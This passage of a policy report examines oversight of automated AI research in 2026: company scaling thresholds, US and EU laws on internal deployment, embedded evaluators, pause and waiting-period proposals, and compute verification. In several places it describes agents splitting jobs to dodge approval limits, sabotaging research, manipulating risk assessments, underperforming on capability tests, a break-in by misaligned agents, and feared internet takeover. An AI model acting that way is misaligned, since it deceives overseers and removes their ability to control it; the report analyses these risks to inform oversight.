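The regulator would see that agents had gained freedom to train models but not to change their own monitoring. It would then ask why the company had relaxed the rules, and whether defects or incidents had increased since. An agent that has become much more reliable may need less supervision, so the change isn't necessarily reckless.

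A company could follow this list and still have almost no oversight. If one person has to approve 480 requests in an eight-hour day, each request gets one minute. An agent could also get around approval by splitting a large job. Two hundred runs, each using 0.5% of frontier compute and continuing from the last, would add up to a full frontier training run. An agent told to avoid delays might do this without anyone intending it.

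Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that written permissions may not match practice and that approval can be perfunctory. A regulator could ask how long approvals take and how often people refuse approval. It could also count compute across every run that contributes to the same model. Interviews with staff would help show whether managers routinely grant exceptions.

### The companies' own thresholds

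The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI R&D. The first is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is for progress to become twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, their combined effect is ninefold, so doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9).

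Anthropic decided in November that it had reached this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November that bases the decision on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. A document dated one day earlier says that Anthropic does not believe its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but they show how much depends on the company's judgement.

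At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic alignment tests and risk reports with outside review. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that their models won't significantly help even state-backed thieves or malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit alone to meeting that standard.

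Anthropic's policy covers internal models. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than the models it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, so a slow assessment delays disclosure.

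Outside review is required when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI R&D threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge the report's conclusions. The November decision may not have triggered this requirement, because it did not rest on current models. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request a review, and the trust must approve the reviewers.

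OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level when its help, measured against a 2024 baseline, is equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This triggers stricter security. The "Critical" level requires either full automation of AI R&D or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That fivefold speed-up is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

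The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate a research team's work at comparable cost. It recommends stronger security for the second level. Google DeepMind's main worry in 2025, according to a passage quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, was that people would misuse such models to build or spread other powerful AI. This explains the emphasis on preventing theft, but security against theft does little to stop an AI agent from sabotaging research from inside.

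Companies can also rewrite their policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. In February 2026, the company separated what it would do alone from what it wanted the whole industry to do. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but the change leaves outsiders with a less definite promise to enforce.

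### What the law requires

According to GovAI, company frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Kwon and Casper analysed these laws as they stood in January 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The public reports they require therefore don't cover models that stay inside the company.

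Both laws separately require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Explicit | Explicit, for models with a connection to New York | Probable, but untested |
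| Regular information for regulators | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | General safety framework; detailed reports only for models on the market |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Reporting applies throughout a model's life |

In both states, the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

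Neither state defines "extensively", so a company would have to guess whether it covers ten researchers using a model day and night, or thousands of agents using it for a week. Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that passes an assessment in January and then receives new training and new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons grow by almost 80% between one quarterly summary and the next.

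Regulators can't easily check the summaries either, because companies don't have to include the underlying test results. New York requires large developers to register every two years, so officials know whom to watch, but the register doesn't show which systems those developers use internally. California has no register, but it protects employees who report concerns if their job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

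The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper interpret as including internal deployment. The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that commercial model development shouldn't qualify. Under the code of practice, developers must assess risks throughout a model's life and again when they judge that its capabilities have changed materially.

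A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, training data and the model itself, but they would first have to know that a company had a system that warranted a request. The law's ban on deploying a system without complying would apply only once the developer released it to others. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

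### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator who works inside a company can ask about things a summary leaves out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees' and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

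OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other data to review, and it could redact any non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This lets readers know when evidence is missing, though they can't check it. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration showed that the missing evidence can be the most informative.

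Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes changing this through legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also proposes speed limits. A law could extend the arrangement to developers that would never volunteer for it.

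### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Oversight takes time, and a developer that checks its agents carefully may fall behind one that doesn't. Kwon and Casper add that a badly drawn line between research and deployment could burden legitimate research. But much of the proposed disclosure would take little extra work. Companies already track research spending for tax purposes and have to decide what their agents may do. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, not counting Anthropic's staff time. Better security is far more expensive, although it also protects the company's most valuable property.

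The need for secrecy is harder to deal with. Compute figures would reveal a company's strategy to rivals, and an attacker could use a detailed permission list to choose which agents to hijack. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports, perhaps as averages for the whole industry. Averages would protect secrets but could hide a company where AI leads far more of the research than elsewhere. If AI led 10% of the research at each of four developers and 60% at a fifth, the average would be only 20%. Governments would therefore need figures for each company, even if the public saw only the average.

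Disclosure could also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026) criticised the accord, summarising its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

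A company might understate how much it has automated for fear that the government would intervene. AI systems could also corrupt the evidence. Anthropic warns that beyond its threshold, AI might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be highly capable of manipulating it. Outside evaluators can reduce both problems by collecting their own data and running their own tests, such as telling an agent to sabotage an experiment and checking whether the monitors notice.

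Even if monitors catch 95% of planted attempts in such a test, a misaligned agent that made 20 real attempts, each as easy to spot as the planted ones, would have a 64% chance of succeeding unnoticed at least once (1 − 0.95^20). The monitors would almost certainly catch some of the other attempts, but the company would still have to act on that warning. OpenAI was slow to act on the early signs before the Hugging Face break-in. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

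## Should automated AI research be slowed, and could a limit be enforced?

Many of the people building advanced AI want the world to be able to slow its development, but few of their employers would slow down alone. Inspectors could probably learn to check whether companies comply with a limit on large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for months. Compliance with a limit on automated AI research would be much harder to check, because AI agents can do a lot of that research on a small share of a company's chips.

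### The forms a limit could take

The bluntest limit is a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human approval, which the Beijing signatories wanted. Nolan reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that more than 100 protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety concerns. A ban needs a clear line between self-improvement and ordinary AI assistance, and the Beijing wording doesn't provide one.

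Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider narrower limits, including a cap on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. If a government let the time horizon of a developer's best model double only once every six months, public models would take about 25 months to reach three-month projects, instead of the 15 months that METR's trend implies. Such a cap would restrict developers only if progress were fast. But a developer close to the cap would have a reason to make its model do badly on the test, and a model could get much better at AI research without improving on the tasks the government had chosen.

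Governments could also set conditions that a developer must meet before it expands automated research, such as reliable monitoring of its agents or consultation with people outside the company. A well-prepared developer would lose hardly any time. Another option is to pause particular workloads after an incident, for example by having data-centre operators stop the research agents but keep serving customers. OpenAI similarly chose to pause part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. Operators could pause research quickly only if they already knew which jobs were research, so Chan and colleagues want them to work out procedures with companies and governments in advance.

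An international agreement could include any of these limits. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign whose supporters include former heads of state and Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so.

### What the companies and their staff want

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic promised to help build the necessary systems, but its pledge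 doesn't require it to slow down until they exist.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324. Fortune (2026) lists among them Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was much easier to sign than a call to slow down now, because it sought only the means to slow down if that ever became necessary.

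OpenAI as a company supported the effort. It said AI might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A week before the employees' statement, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

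By September, Amodei thought companies must now slow the improvement of their models, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

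Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He believes one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. This reasonably answers the objection that developers would waste a pause, provided they actually move people and compute into safety work.

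He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on limits with government support, and that democratic governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to companies setting the pace themselves, and points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race. A coordinated slowdown could help it stay ahead, which doesn't make the proposal wrong but is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules.

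### What political leaders and Anthropic's critics want

The Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day.

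The leaders warned that AI could develop faster than people can manage its risks, but they did not ask anyone to slow down and did not mention self-improvement. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, though testing before public release would not slow the research that a model does inside the company developing it. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. It could eventually oversee a limit on automated research.

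Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, considered the call a good first step but not enough. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) supports a proposal by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. Amodei's plan instead lets development continue while the safety work catches up.

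On 18 November, the eve of Anthropic's first day of trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it is not a safe AI company. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the mathematician Peter Scholze and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. They did not ask for a pause, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of support for one.

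In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, demands that Anthropic stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

Ten days after the critics' statement appeared, Nolan quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This general defence did not address the charge about self-improvement. Amodei gave a fuller argument in his second essay on pacing, also published in November. He wrote that when Anthropic adopts a good practice, rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers, and that this works best if Anthropic leads. He conceded that Anthropic's lead also speeds up the whole field.

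Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators a month after Anthropic announced that it had done so. But OpenAI had just had a serious incident, which may have been the reason instead. Nobody has measured whether such improvements in safety outweigh the danger from faster progress.

### A wait between generations

Amodei's second essay also proposes a legal waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The proposal is meant to set a limit within self-improvement, which he regards as a spectrum from AI-written code for filtering data to models that build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks no company should attempt the latter. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version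 of the waiting period as an experiment, according to passages quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

If one round of the loop takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer, and a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. The effect grows as rounds get shorter, so if a round took two weeks, even Anthropic's 14-day wait would halve the pace. Ord also showed that growth can become infinite only if generation time shrinks towards zero, which a fixed wait prevents. The rule would therefore slow an intelligence explosion far more than it would slow today's research.

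It has two gaps. Older models can continue the research during the wait. A developer could also improve its models in many small steps, none large enough to count as "significantly" more capable, unless the agency added the steps together.

Häggström, who thinks Amodei's plan will probably lead to human extinction, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations, the waits would delay this by only 84 days (6 × 14), even if all research stopped during them. With 90-day waits, the delay would be 540 days, or about a year and a half. He says Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same.

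He wants the company to stop unconditionally. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it. Anthropic objected in June that a pause by one company would change who leads the race without starting the wider public discussion that is needed.

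If the leader stops and a rival four months behind continues at the same speed, the frontier stops advancing for only four months. The delay might be longer if the rival had been relying on the leader's ideas. The larger benefit would have to come from the second half of SURA, if the shock of a leading company stopping persuaded governments to act. Nobody can calculate how likely that is, and the company could try this only once.

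### The case against limits, and the replies

Companies' most common objection to slowing down is competition. Each may prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

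This is a good argument against slowing down alone but a weaker one against an agreement, because the usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma is a rule that binds everyone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to deep and fairly quick cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. They add that states may cooperate only if they can check one another's compliance. The dilemma also changes if companies believe the winner would lose control of what it built, since winning would then be worth much less.

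Delay would also mean that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The number of such deaths depends on assumptions, but a rough estimate is possible. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent half of these deaths, and that slowing research for a year delays this by a year. The delay would then lead to 30 million deaths. Suppose also that a loss of control would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay would save more lives than it loses if it reduced the chance of that disaster by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion).

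The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. On his estimate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed just 4% of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should reject the delay, because even removing the whole risk would not make up for the harm from the delay. The calculation probably overstates that harm, since clinical trials and manufacturing would hold up many cures anyway. It also leaves out future generations and every disaster short of extinction.

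Governments could abuse the power to set limits. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow research at every company except its favourite. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. Outsiders therefore could not judge its reasons. A law with published thresholds would leave officials less discretion than such an order. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and applying the rules only to very large amounts of compute, so that inspectors have no reason to look at ordinary people's computers.

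### What inspectors could check

In its June essay, Anthropic warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. It cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a case where verification worked, but said such systems took decades to build.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about very large projects, which they define as those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and worked out what an inspector would need to establish. If a country declared that one of its data centres had spent three months training a certain model, inspectors would check that the training really produced that model and that the model met the agreed rules. They would also have to account for the rest of the data centre's computing time and make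 sure that the country had no hidden data centres. All of these checks would need to be strong, because a country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest one.

They describe six ways of gathering the evidence:

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers may be untrustworthy |
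| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The most powerful versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computation and repeat parts of the declared work | Small workloads can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
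| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The methods of detecting violations are largely independent, so several imperfect ones can work well together. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a violator would have a 12.5% chance of escaping all three (0.5^3). Governments could set up whistleblower schemes and interviews fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers substantially improve them.

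Small projects are the main gap in enforcement. Chan and colleagues estimate that if inspectors could account for 99% of the computation at a company the size of OpenAI, the missing 1% could run 200,000 AI researchers once AI systems were as good as top human researchers. These AI researchers would have little compute for experiments, and the company would still need a large training run to turn their discoveries into a much better frontier model. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing that run. A verified pause on large training runs would therefore delay the use of secret research without preventing it.

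The discoveries would also accumulate. If software improvements kept doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, a developer that did research throughout a one-year pause could end it with training methods more than six times as efficient (2^(12/4.5) ≈ 6.3). Progress might then jump as soon as the pause ended.

The same trend would weaken any limit set at a fixed number of chips. A model that takes three months to train on 10,000 chips today could be trained in the same time on 1,000 chips about 15 months from now. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting smaller data centres, or limit research as well. Research might slow if researchers could not test their ideas in large training runs, and that would give governments more time.

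Of the 2026 proposals, a pause on large training runs suits these methods best. A cap on capability gains is harder to enforce, because inspectors would need good tests as well as access to every large model. The waiting period depends on what a company does with a model internally, so inspectors would have to distinguish agents working on the next model from agents writing other software. Chip features and network taps might make this possible even for small projects, but these methods aren't ready.

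Human approval leaves no reliable trace in a model, its data or its code. An inspector enforcing the Beijing red line would have to rely mostly on company records, interviews and whistleblowers to find out whether a person really made a decision.

Even perfect inspection would not guarantee safety. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to show that a technical rule, such as a limit on training compute, reduces the danger. Someone also has to act on violations. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports suspected violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and leaves enforcement to governments.

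### Washington and Beijing

An agreement would achieve little without the United States, home to the leading developers, and China, home to their strongest foreign competitors. Neither signed the leaders' call in September or the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French president's office published on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

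The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments, such as the September accord with six AI companies, and on restricting foreigners' access to American technology. It has not adopted a limit on automated AI research. China has not either, although scientists from its leading institutions helped write the Beijing red lines.

The United States and China fear each other's progress in AI, which has weakened support for stricter rules in both countries. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that American technology lobbyists had turned Congress away from regulation by arguing that it would let China take the lead. The Chinese government had also retreated from stricter proposals, amid arguments that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. In the summer of 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives in France, and the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva.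 Brookings (2026) concluded that these meetings revealed a widening divide between the two countries.

The United States and China have still found some agreement on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up during a Chinese state visit to Washington in September 2026, a move Amodei praised in his November essay. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents to build confidence between rivals. They also want governments to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and to decide whether and how they would deter another country from rapidly expanding its automated AI research. A hotline could help prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it gives neither side a way to check what the other's data centres are doing. Brakel wants countries to invest now in hardware that could make those checks possible, so that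 it is ready if Washington and Beijing decide to make a deal.
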